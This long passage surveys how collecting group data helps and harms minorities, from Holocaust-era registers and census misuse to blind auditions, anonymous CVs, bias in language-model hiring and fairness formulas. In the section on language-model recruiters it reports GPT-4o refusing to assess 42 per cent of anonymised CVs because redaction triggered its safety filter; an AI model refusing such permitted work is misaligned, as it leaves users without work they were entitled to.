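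In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop asking about gender identity on their forms, and the Justice Department then dropped the question from the National Crime Victimization Survey. Survey data from 2017 and 2018 had shown that transgender people were victims of violence about four times as often as other people. Without the question, nobody can use the survey to find out whether that is still true.

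Trump also made federal agencies less likely to act on statistical evidence of discrimination. In April 2025 he told them to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", where a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intends it to. Disparate impact complaints usually depend on comparing groups.

### Proving discrimination without population data

Some discrimination is easy to prove without statistics. The 1988 case about Gypsies began with signs at a London pub that read "No travellers". The European Court of Human Rights said in the Ostrava judgment that applicants can prove even indirect discrimination without statistical evidence.

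The most powerful alternative to official statistics is paired testing, which compares the treatment of invented applicants who differ only in the trait in question. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Those with typically white names received a callback 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with typically Black names 6.45 per cent. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the names must have caused the difference. Population statistics can rarely show what caused a difference. France keeps no ethnic statistics, but its law has allowed such tests as evidence in criminal courts since 2006.

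Testers can apply for a flat or queue outside a nightclub, but they can't arrange for social workers to investigate matched pairs of families or for matched patients to catch COVID-19. A test of employers also measures how those selected for the test respond to the names used, not how many people lose jobs because of such responses.

Individual complaints have the opposite weakness, since they concern real events but come only from people willing to complain. In 2016, Ghana's human rights commission received 78 reports from people with HIV and members of key populations. Of these, 21 were about the disclosure of confidential health information and only three about the denial of health services. Clinics may have turned away more people than these reports show, because a man who has to tell an official about illegal sex in order to complain will probably stay silent.

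The epistemic reading of the visibility claim is therefore too strong if it covers all discrimination. It holds best where each decision looks reasonable by itself. In Ostrava, officials could cite a psychological test for each child and the parents' consent. The Czech courts had reviewed the placements case by case and found nothing unlawful.

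## When being visible does harm

The campaigners in Ostrava had to find out which pupils were Roma before they could prove discrimination. Officials who want to harm a group also need to know who belongs to it, and in several countries they found that information already on file. Critics of the visibility claim therefore object that institutions often use people's records to treat them unfairly.

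### The Dutch population register

*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases in which officials used population records for genocide, internment or forced migration, or tried to extend those records when such abuse was likely. Six of the ten concern the Holocaust, and the best known is that of the Netherlands.

Dutch municipalities had registered their residents since 1850. From 1938, two years before Germany occupied the country, each resident had a card that clerks updated whenever the person moved. The country's chief statistician boasted that the system followed people "from cradle to grave", and expected it to simplify administration and help social research.

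The cards showed who belonged to a Jewish congregation, but the Nazis defined Jews by their grandparents. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009), a study of how much registration mattered to the murder of the Jews, describes how the occupiers got information on descent. J. L. Lentz, the Dutch official in charge of the registers, warned that tracing everyone's descent would take years. The occupiers instead ordered anyone with a Jewish grandparent to report to the local authorities in early 1941. About 160,000 people did, and very few refused, partly because many assumed officials could find them anyway.

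Clerks marked the cards of people classed as Jewish with a J and a clip. In 1942 mayors sent new address lists to the office that organised the deportations, and the authorities used the addresses to summon most Jews by post or take them from their homes.

*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) puts the survival rate of Jews in the Netherlands at 27 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in Belgium and 75 per cent in France. Seltzer and Anderson think the register helps explain the gap. They add that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, probably because the refugees avoided registering.

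Both points are weaker than they look. Belgium and France registered their Jews too, though France did so less carefully. Croes found no national difference in survival between German and Dutch Jews, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum counts about 25,000 refugees from the German Reich among those who registered.

Survival also varied greatly between Dutch towns. It was 12 per cent in Winschoten and 52 per cent in Enschede, although both had registered Jews in the same way. Croes concludes that registration could at most make persecution easier. That is right within limits, but comparing towns can't show what would have happened without a register, because every town had one and it may have lowered survival in all of them.

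Tammes therefore compared 21 occupied or collaborating countries and regions.

| Registration of Jews | Share of Jews killed |
|---|---|
| Before deportation or killing | 18% (Bulgaria) to 92% (Kavala, in Greece) |
| Partial, or only later | 50% (Romania) to 95% (Latvia) |
| None | 90% to 100%, except in Denmark |

The killers in the Holocaust did not need a register to find Jews. In much of eastern Europe they shot people near their homes, with help from local collaborators who knew who was Jewish. Denmark was the exception. The Germans raided the Jewish community's offices there for names in 1943 but found little, and after someone leaked the deportation plan, Danes ferried about 7,200 Jews to Sweden.

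Tammes found no significant effect of registration by itself. But the analysis covered only 21 cases, and the places without registers differed from the Netherlands in almost every other way. A register probably mattered most where the persecutors worked by summons and deportation and could not count on neighbours to point people out. Tammes, too, thinks registration contributed to the high Dutch death rate.

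### Census maps and identity cards

The American government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, from the West Coast in 1942. The Census Bureau had published its first special figures on Japanese Americans two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It later gave the army maps showing how many lived on each city block and sent a senior statistician to San Francisco to help.

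The maps showed how many Japanese Americans lived on each block, without naming them. Seltzer and Anderson call such figures "mesodata", meaning statistics for areas small enough that people can use the figures to plan local operations. An officer who knows that 43 Japanese Americans live on a block knows how many bus seats he needs and can tell when someone is missing. A promise to keep individual answers confidential doesn't protect anyone from this use of the counts.

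The Census Bureau denied for decades that it had also handed over names. In 2007, after Seltzer and Anderson had searched the archives again, Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reported that government records confirmed it had. According to the Los Angeles Times (2007), the Secret Service asked in August 1943 for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C., because of reported threats to President Roosevelt, one of them from a man who was already in a mental hospital. This disclosure was separate from the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

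Seltzer and Anderson said the Census Bureau had broken no law, Fordham University reported. Congress had suspended the confidentiality of census answers in March 1942, and the bureau had helped lobby for the change.

In Rwanda, record-keeping helped create the division that killers later used. "Hutu" and "Tutsi" were fairly loose categories until the 1930s, when the Belgian colonial government registered everyone as one or the other, at first to favour the Tutsi. The register and the identity cards based on it outlasted Belgian rule. Up to the genocide of 1994, local offices sent annual lists of residents by ethnicity to the capital.

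Seltzer and Anderson say that the organisers used this information to plan the killing, but that historians have yet to work out its role in detail. The role of the cards is clearer. Militiamen at roadblocks demanded them and killed people whose cards said "Tutsi". Having no card gave little protection, since the militiamen might assume the traveller was hiding something.

The "ultimate safeguard", according to Seltzer and Anderson, is not to collect the group label. The Dutch removed religion from their census and population register soon after the war, and Rwanda took ethnicity off its identity cards after the genocide. But without the label, officials can no longer measure discrimination, which is what campaigners in France and Germany complain about. A sample survey partly solves this problem. By asking one household in a hundred, a statistician can learn whether a minority is poorer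 than its neighbours, but the police would find very few addresses in her files.

### Hoffmann on the terms of inclusion

Hoffmann's *Terms of inclusion* (2020) argues that adding dark-skinned faces to a dataset can do harm even though the companies doing it are not planning deportations. Hoffmann borrows an idea from the political scientist Cynthia Enloe, who described how a society gradually comes to depend on military values and to find them normal. She thinks talk of inclusion similarly leads society to depend on data technology and find it normal. She calls this "discursive violence", meaning ways of speaking that make harmful conditions seem acceptable and so keep other kinds of violence possible.

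She argues that when a company invites people in, it still decides whom to admit and what they must accept, and anyone who rejects those terms can only withdraw. The dating app Tinder added gender options after reports that transgender users were being harassed, and advertised the change. Those users could now describe themselves better, but only as one of the types the company recognised, and they had to manage their own safety by adjusting their profiles.

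Hoffmann also says that inclusion treats harm as a gap to be filled. A company admits that its product has hurt people but blames something missing, such as dark-skinned faces in the training data or boxes on a form. The remedy is then always more data or a better design. She complains of a "near total absence of the word 'no'" in data ethics, because hardly anybody asks whether a company should build the product at all.

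Her most striking example is the hiring of low-paid workers to photograph unhoused people and students, without making the purpose clear, to diversify face data. Press reports in 2019 identified the company as Google. Workers for a staffing agency offered five-dollar gift cards for face scans and looked for people with darker skin, so that a new phone would recognise all its buyers. The dataset presumably became more balanced, but few of the unhoused people in Atlanta were going to buy the phone, which cost $799.

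Finally, inclusion makes people more dependent on the company that left them out. If the harm is a technical gap, only technical experts can repair it, and they usually work for the company that caused it. The company gets good publicity for the repair, collects more detailed data that it can use for advertising, and may persuade regulators to leave it alone.

Hoffmann describes her reading of the evidence as selective and meant to provoke. Much of it consists of advertisements and mission statements, which show how companies talk but not whether such talk weakens opposition. In a footnote she reports that IBM, which had released a more balanced face dataset after the *Gender Shades* audit, later said it would give up face recognition, and that Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling it to the police. Several years of talk about inclusive face data evidently didn't stop people from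 opposing the technology.

Her argument also applies to some systems better than others. If a city bans police use of face recognition, the people the technology used to misidentify lose little. But if a program that would miss cancer in a patient with dark skin is banned, she still needs a diagnosis.

### Surveillance

McKane Andrus found in interviews that companies seldom hold the labels auditors want. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Andrus and Sarah Villeneuve later asked what could go wrong if companies did hold them. They point out that disadvantaged communities are often subjected to invasive and experimental data collection in the name of better services.

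In one early case, the authorities at the San Carlos reservation in Arizona counted the Native Americans there in 1884 and made each man wear a numbered brass tag. Seltzer and Anderson quote an officer who found the tags very convenient because he did not need to learn "Indian names". To catch some deer poachers, he walked down a line of men, read their tags and picked out the ones he wanted. The men were present, labelled as a group and exactly identified in his books, but they had no recognition at all.

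People also change what they say when they know someone is watching. Far fewer users of the gay dating app Grindr stated their HIV status after learning that the company had shared it with analytics firms. Those who stopped lost an easy way to tell partners, even if nobody misused the data.

Roderic Crooks, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, thinks scholars of data justice understate this harm. He argues that capturing data is itself a way for a state to sort minorities and limit their freedom, and that people who live under such surveillance learn nothing from another description of it.

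### Being put in the wrong category

A system can also record someone incorrectly. Andrus and Villeneuve distinguish between cases where a suitable category exists but the person is put in the wrong one, and cases where no suitable category exists. For example, a clerk may record a transgender woman as male although the form has a box for women, while a non-binary person may find that the form offers only "male" and "female".

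Airport body scanners, which Hoffmann mentions, show how being visible can do harm. For years, American security officers had to select male or female before each scan, and the software flagged anything that did not fit its standard for a body of that sex. A transgender passenger's body alone could set off the alarm and lead to a search.

Programs that guess gender from a face make such mistakes on a large scale, because they treat gender as something visible. Even *Gender Shades*, which exposed these programs' errors, sorted the politicians it studied into men and women.

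Adding more options to a form only partly solves the problem. Facebook went from two gender options to 56 in 2014, but a stored answer can go out of date, and Andrus and Villeneuve warn that a platform may ignore what users say about themselves. An accurate label can also be dangerous, because a hostile official can search a database for people marked as transgender.

It often helps to ask what a field in a record is for. England's health service has sent automatic invitations for cervical screening to patients registered as female, so a trans man who has a cervix but is registered as male might not get one. The same field recorded both how to address the patient and which organs he has. Separate fields would let the clinic address him correctly and still invite him, though his record would then reveal more about him.

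### Inclusion on worse terms

People whom lenders used to refuse may now be able to borrow, but on ruinous terms. The sociologists Louise Seamster and Raphaël Charron-Chénier call this predatory inclusion, meaning that a group gains access to something it was formerly denied, but under conditions that undermine the benefit.

The historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor describes a large-scale case in *Race for Profit* (2019). After 1968 the American government insured mortgages for poor Black buyers whom lenders had long turned away. Speculators sold many of these buyers run-down houses at inflated prices. Lenders had little reason to object, because the government covered their losses when a buyer defaulted.

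An audit that compares only approval rates can miss unequal loan terms. Suppose a bank approves 60 per cent of Black applicants and 60 per cent of white applicants for a thirty-year loan of $100,000, but charges white borrowers 6 per cent interest and equally creditworthy Black borrowers 10 per cent. Each white borrower pays about $600 a month and each Black borrower about $878, a difference of about $100,000 over the life of the loan.

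Countrywide, once among America's largest mortgage lenders, agreed in 2011 to pay $335 million to settle Justice Department claims that it had discriminated against Black and Hispanic borrowers. The department said Countrywide had charged over 200,000 of them more than similar white borrowers, and had steered over 10,000 into subprime loans. Being in the market made these borrowers targets, but investigators could make the comparison that helped prove it because American mortgage lenders have to record race.

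### Who controls a people's data

Individual consent doesn't protect a group when data about some members reveal something about the rest. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to Arizona State University researchers for what they understood to be work on diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations, and the migration findings contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. The conclusions affected members who had never given blood as well as those who had. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples.

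Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty hold that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their members, lands and culture. The history of American censuses helps explain why. Seltzer and Anderson report that between 1830 and 1835, agents counted the Choctaw, Creek and Eastern Cherokee in connection with their forced removal from land east of the Mississippi. Native Americans had little or no say in these counts or in most later ones.

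The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance meant them to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR suits a researcher who wants to reuse frozen blood samples, but under CARE the researcher would also ask whether the people concerned agreed to the new use and gain anything from it.

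Peoples who seek data sovereignty can still want to be counted. A tribe whose reservation the census undercounts, for example, may want both a better count and control over the results. The principles are not law, however, and they work best for peoples with a government that can give or refuse consent. Transgender people have no council that could authorise a study of them, and even a tribal council may not represent members who disagree with it or live elsewhere.

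### Collecting labels in order to be fair

Group labels gathered to detect discrimination can cause any of these harms. Andrus and Villeneuve describe two more dangers that arise even when the collector means well.

One harm comes from reuse, because people who agree to one use of their data can't judge later uses in advance. In 2019 the American government developed a program called PATTERN to estimate which federal prisoners would reoffend and to choose suitable courses for them. In March 2020 officials began using it to help decide whom to move out of prison during the pandemic. Nobody had designed it for that or consulted the people whose records went into it. The new use may still have been better than having no system, and the prisoners sent home were surely pleased.

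The other danger is that whoever holds the data gets to define unfairness. A company may compare its product's error rates for men and women, find them equal and declare the product fair, while women complain about a problem the company never measured.

Andrus and Villeneuve don't rule out collecting such data, but they want companies to tell people what the data are for and who will see them, and to check later whether people still agree. They also point out that interviews and small studies can reveal unequal treatment without a label on every user. They list risks but don't estimate how often these occur, so a hospital can't tell from their paper whether recording patients' language is worth it. Recording it was probably worthwhile in the hospital whose sepsis patients lacked Spanish leaflets.

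### When the authorities already know

Even safe and accurate data may achieve nothing. Crooks and Currie (2021), in *Numbers will not save us*, describe a young organiser in South Los Angeles, whom they call Manuela. She read police reports and court transcripts and recorded killings by officers in a database. Journalists took notice, but she was deeply ambivalent about the work, which was distressing because such deaths were common in the lives of people around her. University researchers and other outsiders used the database without helping to pay for it, and often left out the victims' names.

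Crooks and Currie call her position a double bind. Officials ask for evidence, so a community with little money spends its time documenting harms it has lived through and the state's own files already show. People with more resources then benefit more from the result. Crooks and Currie cite a comparison of four projects in Kenya, India and Indonesia, in which residents helped to map poor urban neighbourhoods that officials had neglected. Residents benefited, including through some paid work, but the outside organisations and data professionals benefited more.

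Evidence changes a decision only if ignorance was the obstacle. If a police department already knows how many people it kills and doesn't want to change, a better count gives it no new reason to. In England, for example, collecting school statistics on Gypsy and Traveller pupils has not closed the gap those statistics record.

Crooks and Currie recommend using data to rouse supporters, not to persuade opponents. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks democracy depends more on open conflict than on consensus. The Youth Justice Coalition in Los Angeles put this into practice by pairing the dates and places of police killings with the words of relatives and witnesses. The Occupy movement's slogan "We are the 99 percent" used a statistic to invite people to join.

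Crooks and Currie don't show that their approach works better, and they leave detailed case studies for later. They also don't argue for staying uncounted, since organisers need figures to rouse people. The Ostrava pupils won by the method Crooks and Currie distrust, but only because a court could make the Czech government answer.

### Whether absence is any fairer

Defenders of the visibility claim can accept nearly all of this. They reply that these harms show that visibility is insufficient or badly governed, but don't show that absence is fair. Chmielewski's point that exclusion can begin with making people visible fits this reply, because defenders claim only that visibility is necessary for fair treatment.

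The reply handles several cases well. The borrower paying 10 per cent is complaining about the price, and returning her to a time when no bank would lend to her wouldn't fix that. The trans man needs a better record. Being missing from records did not save Jews in Latvia and Lithuania, who were murdered even though no complete register of them existed.

The "badly governed" explanation is less convincing for population registers, because it suggests that someone could have governed them well. The Dutch register was well run and had respectable purposes, but an occupying army took it over. America's census law protected Japanese Americans' answers until Congress suspended the protection. Officials who collect data can promise only how their own government will use it.

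A small risk may outweigh the benefits of registering. Suppose a woman without immigration papers would save $1,000 a year by registering with a clinic, but registering would add one percentage point to her yearly chance of deportation, and deportation would cost her $200,000 in lost earnings. Her expected loss is $2,000 a year, twice what she saves. She doesn't know the real probability, and she can't take back the address she gave the clinic if the government changes.

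### People who are safer unrecorded

Undocumented migrants in the United States face this choice when they file taxes. Many have filed returns for years, using numbers that the tax agency issues to people who have no Social Security number. The agency had long assured them that their returns were confidential. In April 2025 it agreed to share some taxpayers' addresses with the immigration authorities, and lawsuits followed. Migrants who had filed returns were now easier to find than those who had worked for cash.

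An undocumented migrant may not be safe just because she withholds her immigration status. Andrus and Villeneuve note that officials can sometimes infer a person's status from other data, such as country of birth, language and contacts. To stay safe, she may therefore have to avoid many systems that don't collect this information.

Staying unrecorded doesn't get these migrants fair treatment. A cook whose employer keeps his last month's wages can't safely complain, and a mother may put off taking a sick child to hospital. Staying unrecorded also harms their neighbours, because an area whose residents avoid the census gets less public money. The reply is still correct, then, that absence isn't fair, but it doesn't follow that these migrants should come forward, because many of them would be worse off if they were found.

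The causal reading of the visibility claim, that absence from data makes worse treatment more likely, therefore depends on who holds the data. It is plausible for a clinic that wants to treat everyone in its area, but backwards for an agency whose task is to deport people, because better data only helps it deport them. But one can pass its records to the other, so Linnet Taylor's conflict between being counted and being left alone has no single resolution for these migrants.

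Some authorities try to give people official recognition without exposing them to harm. In January 2015, New York City began issuing identity cards to any resident who could prove identity and address, whatever their immigration status. At first it kept copies of applicants' documents, such as foreign passports, which could have helped someone pick out immigrants. The city's law allowed it to destroy the copies, and after the 2016 presidential election two state legislators sued to stop it. A judge ruled for the city in 2017, and by then it had stopped keeping copies for new applicants. It still holds cardholders' names and addresses, but citizens carry the card too, so being on the list doesn't reveal that someone is undocumented.

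## Equal treatment through anonymity and universal provision

New York's identity card protects undocumented residents because it doesn't show their immigration status. Some institutions go further and try to treat people equally by not finding out who they are. Examiners mark scripts that carry numbers instead of names, and musicians audition behind a screen. If these practices work, people can be treated fairly because the person judging them doesn't know who they are, which challenges the view that visibility is necessary for fair treatment.

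An examiner who doesn't know a student's name still closely assesses the student's ability. The philosopher Ian Carter defended a more radical kind of blindness, in which an institution declines to assess ability as well.

### Opacity respect

In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), Carter began with an old puzzle. Egalitarians usually say that people are equals because they can reason, make plans and take responsibility for what they do. But some people do these things better than others, which raises the question of why they don't deserve more respect. John Rawls had replied that what matters is a "range property", which a person either has or lacks, just as every point inside a circle is equally inside it, however close to the edge. Carter thought this was incomplete because it doesn't explain why we should care only whether people have the property and not how capable they are.

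Carter's explanation was "opacity respect". Once someone has the minimum capacities of an agent, respecting her means treating her as opaque, by declining to measure how well she reasons or controls herself. Election officials do this when they give every adult one ballot. Southern American states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and on his view such a test would be disrespectful even if officials marked it honestly. Jonathan Wolff had made a related complaint about welfare rules that pay only people who can't find work for lack of talent, because claimants then have to prove to an official that they have no talent.

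Airport security scans everyone's bag, even though some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying a weapon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people see this as the embodiment of fairness. It contrasts the example with the philosopher Benjamin Eva's view that a group that really is riskier should get higher risk scores.

Carter's idea seems to rule out too much, since teachers and employers regularly have to assess people's capacities. Carter (2019) answered this objection in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* by distinguishing two versions of his account. In the first, only the state owes people opacity. In the second, individuals must also refrain from judging each other's basic capacities as agents, and the state must refrain from judging some less basic ones too. Both versions allow a piano teacher to say that a pupil has no sense of rhythm.

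Other philosophers think respect requires paying more attention to the individual. *Respect as an Object of Equal Distribution* contrasts Carter with Anna Elisabetta Galeotti, who sees equal respect as an act of recognition directed at a particular person. The disagreement resembles the one Charles Taylor described between equal dignity and difference.

Opacity respect is a kind of recognition, because officials have to accept that someone is an agent before they can decline to measure how good an agent she is. The officials who ran the literacy tests had refused to accept Black citizens as agents. So Carter's argument counts against collecting detailed records and group labels, but not against the need for recognition.

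### Auditions behind a screen

Until about 1970, the conductors of America's major orchestras largely hand-picked their players, who were mostly men taught by a small number of teachers. Most of these orchestras then opened their auditions, and over the next two decades they began to hold the first round with players hidden behind a heavy cloth or a room divider. Some rolled out a carpet so that footsteps wouldn't give away a player's sex. Where there was no carpet, the personnel manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes and make the footsteps himself.

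Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, used old audition records from eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians, to find out whether auditioning behind a screen helped women. A simple comparison of blind and open auditions could mislead, because the screen may have changed who applied, so they concentrated on musicians who had auditioned both ways. The table shows how often these musicians got through each round or, in the final, won.

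| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Preliminary before a semifinal | 20.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |

The screen appears to help women in every round but the semifinal, where it appears to hurt them. Some of these results come from very few attempts. In the finals, women won 4 of 17 attempts behind a screen and 2 of 23 without one.

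After adjusting for differences between musicians and auditions, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen raised a woman's chances relative to a man's by 11 percentage points in the first kind of preliminary round (standard error 6.7) and by 33 points in the final (standard error 18). Neither estimate is quite statistically significant, which by convention requires an estimate about twice its standard error. In the semifinal, the screen lowered women's relative chances by an estimated 23.5 points (standard error 13.3), and the evidence for this effect is about as strong as for the other two. Goldin and Rouse suggested that juries without a screen were deliberately putting women through to the final.

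They also used the membership lists of eleven orchestras to estimate that blind auditions made a new member 7.5 percentage points more likely to be a woman. That would explain nearly a third of the rise in women's share of new members, from 10 per cent before 1970 to about 35 per cent in the 1990s. This estimate wasn't statistically significant either. They acknowledged this in the paper and said they relied on the evidence as a whole.

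Most people who cited the study left out these caveats, and in 2019 critics re-examined its tables. The data scientist Jonatan Pallesen concluded that it contains "no statistically significant evidence that blind auditions increase the chances of female applicants" (quoted in Hot Air, 2019). He also noticed that without adjustments women did slightly worse behind the screen. Goldin and Rouse had reported this themselves and thought the screen had encouraged less qualified women to apply, but they conceded that they could not show it. According to The Japan Times (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman couldn't work out how they had arrived at their headline claim that the screen raised women's chances by 50 per cent in some preliminary rounds. The 50 per cent figure may come from the first row of the table, since 28.6 is 48 per cent more than 19.3.

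The Japan Times replied that noisy data don't show that the screen had no effect. That is fair, but the most famous experiment on blind hiring is still suggestive evidence at best. *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) extended the analysis and found that orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after introducing blind auditions.

### CVs without names

The French trial of anonymous CVs has a cleaner design, because employers were randomly assigned to see the names or not. After the 2005 riots in the suburbs of Paris and other cities, parliament passed a law requiring firms with more than fifty employees to recruit from anonymous CVs. The government never issued the regulations to enforce it. Instead, the state employment agency ran a voluntary trial in eight of France's hundred or so departments in 2009 and 2010.

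*Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, published by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes the results. The agency invited firms with more than fifty employees that were hiring through it, and 62 per cent agreed to take part. For each vacancy, an agent selected suitable candidates, and a random draw determined whether the firm received ordinary CVs or CVs without the name, sex, age, address and marital status. J-PAL reports a sample of 598 vacancies and 1,268 candidates. The researchers counted candidates as minority if they were immigrants, were children of immigrants or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

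With ordinary CVs, the interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points lower than for others. With anonymous CVs, the gap was 13 points. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points.

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) gives two compatible explanations for its findings. The first is that the firms that volunteered were already well disposed towards minority candidates, and anonymity stopped them from acting on it. The second is that anonymity hid information that could excuse a weak CV. Minority candidates in the sample had more gaps in their work history, and a recruiter who can't see that a man lives on a poor estate doesn't know that the local job market might explain his two years out of work.

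The government dropped the policy in 2015, partly because of these results. But a compulsory scheme would also have covered the 38 per cent of firms that refused to take part in the trial. Anonymity might have helped minority candidates at those firms, but the trial couldn't measure its effect there.

Australian officials resembled the French volunteers. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, asked more than 2,100 public servants in 14 agencies to shortlist five of 16 invented candidates for a senior post. A third saw numbered CVs. The others saw the same CVs with names, in one of two versions with the candidates' sexes swapped, so that Gary Richards in one was Wendy Richards in the other.

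Officials were 2.9 per cent more likely to shortlist a CV with a woman's name than the same CV with only a number, and 3.2 per cent less likely to shortlist it with a man's name. These effects are small, since a typical candidate had a 31 per cent chance of making the shortlist and a 2.9 per cent rise adds less than one percentage point. Officials were 22.2 per cent more likely to choose an Indigenous woman when they could identify her, the only statistically significant result for a single minority candidate. Staff in human resources favoured minority women most, by 41.4 per cent.

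The participants were volunteers and knew that nobody would get the job, so they may have been more generous than they would be with a real vacancy. A later survey found that their attitudes to diversity matched those of their colleagues. Hiscox and colleagues also cite an earlier Australian study, in which researchers sent invented CVs to employers advertising entry-level jobs and found discrimination against ethnic minorities. Removing names would presumably have helped there. Anonymity prevents recruiters from using a candidate's name either to discriminate against the candidate or to favour them.

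### When the recruiter is a language model

Employers increasingly use language models to read applications, and a name can be hidden from a program more reliably than a violinist's identity can be hidden from an audition jury. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, each under twelve male and twelve female first names. On a ten-point scale, the models scored a CV 0.16 points higher on average when it had a woman's name.

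Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender did little to reduce their preference for women, which shrank somewhat in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but grew in Llama 3.3. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the preference. However, GPT-4o then refused to assess 42 per cent of the candidates, because the software used to blank out their names triggered its safety filter.

Here too, anonymity removed an advantage rather than a penalty. Women hold about 11 per cent of managerial posts in Japan, so someone who wants employers to correct this imbalance might prefer to leave the names in.

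A CV without a name can still reveal its owner's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. For example, one candidate might speak Malay and volunteer at a mosque, while another spoke Mandarin and built computers. The 18 models tested scored between 0.93 and 1.00 at identifying the candidates' intended ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 at identifying their gender, where 1 is perfect.

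The models could infer ethnicity from the languages listed on a CV, and gender from hobbies and activities. When the researchers removed the languages, one model's score for inferring ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Although all the candidates for a job had the same qualifications, the models tended to favour CVs with details typical of Chinese and white men. Asking a model to explain its choice sometimes made the bias worse.

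The researchers chose stereotypical details on purpose, so ethnicity is probably harder to infer from real CVs. The Japanese CVs apparently contained few such clues, which would explain why removing the name was enough there. But an employer can't delete everything that hints at ethnicity, because an applicant's language skills may be the reason to hire them.

### Why deleting the label doesn't delete the group

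The same difficulty arises in any program that learns from past decisions. Suppose a bank's managers used to approve 60 per cent of applicants from the ethnic majority and 20 per cent of those from a minority, wherever they lived. The bank wants to be fair, so it deletes ethnicity from its records and trains a program on applicants' postcodes alone.

| District | Majority applicants | Minority applicants | Approved by managers | Approval rate |
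|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 450 | 50 | 280 | 56% |
| South | 100 | 400 | 140 | 28% |

The program approves everyone from a district where managers approved more than half the applicants, so it approves all 500 people from the north and nobody from the south. These 500 include 450 of the 550 majority applicants (82 per cent) and 50 of the 450 minority applicants (11 per cent). The program has no data on anyone's ethnicity, but the gap between the groups' approval rates has grown from 40 percentage points to 71.

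Deleting the postcode may not help if the bank also knows where applicants went to school or where they shop, because this information can reveal which group they belong to. Methods that protect unlabelled groups work only when other data reveal group membership in this way.

COMPAS is often cited as an example of this problem. It doesn't use race, yet ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. This shows that leaving race out doesn't make the results equal. The program may have found a stand-in for race, but different reoffending rates could also produce the same gap.

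The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues argued in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) that designers should give up on blindness. They proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly, and wrote the rule as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and M(x) is the set of chances the system gives x, such as a 70 per cent chance of a loan. D measures how far apart their chances are, and d measures how different the applicants are for the purpose at hand. If d is 0.05, their chances of a loan can differ by no more than five percentage points.

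Measuring how similar two people are can require knowing which group each belongs to. "Fairness Through Awareness" gives an example in which the ablest minority students go into engineering and the less able into finance, while the reverse is true of the majority. A firm that has learned to look for talent among finance graduates will hire the ablest of the majority and the less able of the minority. To recognize that a minority engineer and a majority financier are alike, the firm has to know each candidate's group. The French recruiters who misread gaps in CVs lacked the same kind of knowledge.

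The proposal's weakness is that it depends entirely on d, the distance between two applicants, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply d. But people who disagree about whether two applicants are alike will disagree about d for the same reasons, so the formula doesn't settle which similarities matter. A bank that uses it must at least write down its answer, which others can then object to.

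### Providing for everyone

An institution can avoid having to compare people by giving them all the same thing. If a city builds a ramp at every kerb, a wheelchair user can cross the road without registering as disabled. The ramps also help a woman with a pram and a man who has never told a doctor about his sore knee. A benefit paid to every resident reaches poor people who would never have filled in a form about their income. This is close to Carter's ideal, since no official has to ask what anyone lacks.

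Universal provision is a better counterexample than the orchestra screen to the claim that fair treatment requires visibility. The orchestra at least has an application and a number for the musician behind the screen, but the city has no record of the man with the bad knee.

Universal provision spends part of a fixed budget on people who don't need the help. Suppose a town has a million dollars to spend and 10,000 residents, of whom 1,000 are poor. It can give everyone $100, or give $1,000 to each poor person who applies. If 300 of the poor never apply, they get nothing under the second scheme, but the poor as a whole still get seven times as much. A town that cares most about the worst-off might choose either scheme, depending on how badly off those 300 are.

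Equal payments also don't meet unequal needs. The economist Amartya Sen made this point about disability. A disabled person who has to spend $400 a month on equipment and help is worse off than a neighbour with the same income. To make up the difference, the state has to find out about the disabled person's costs.

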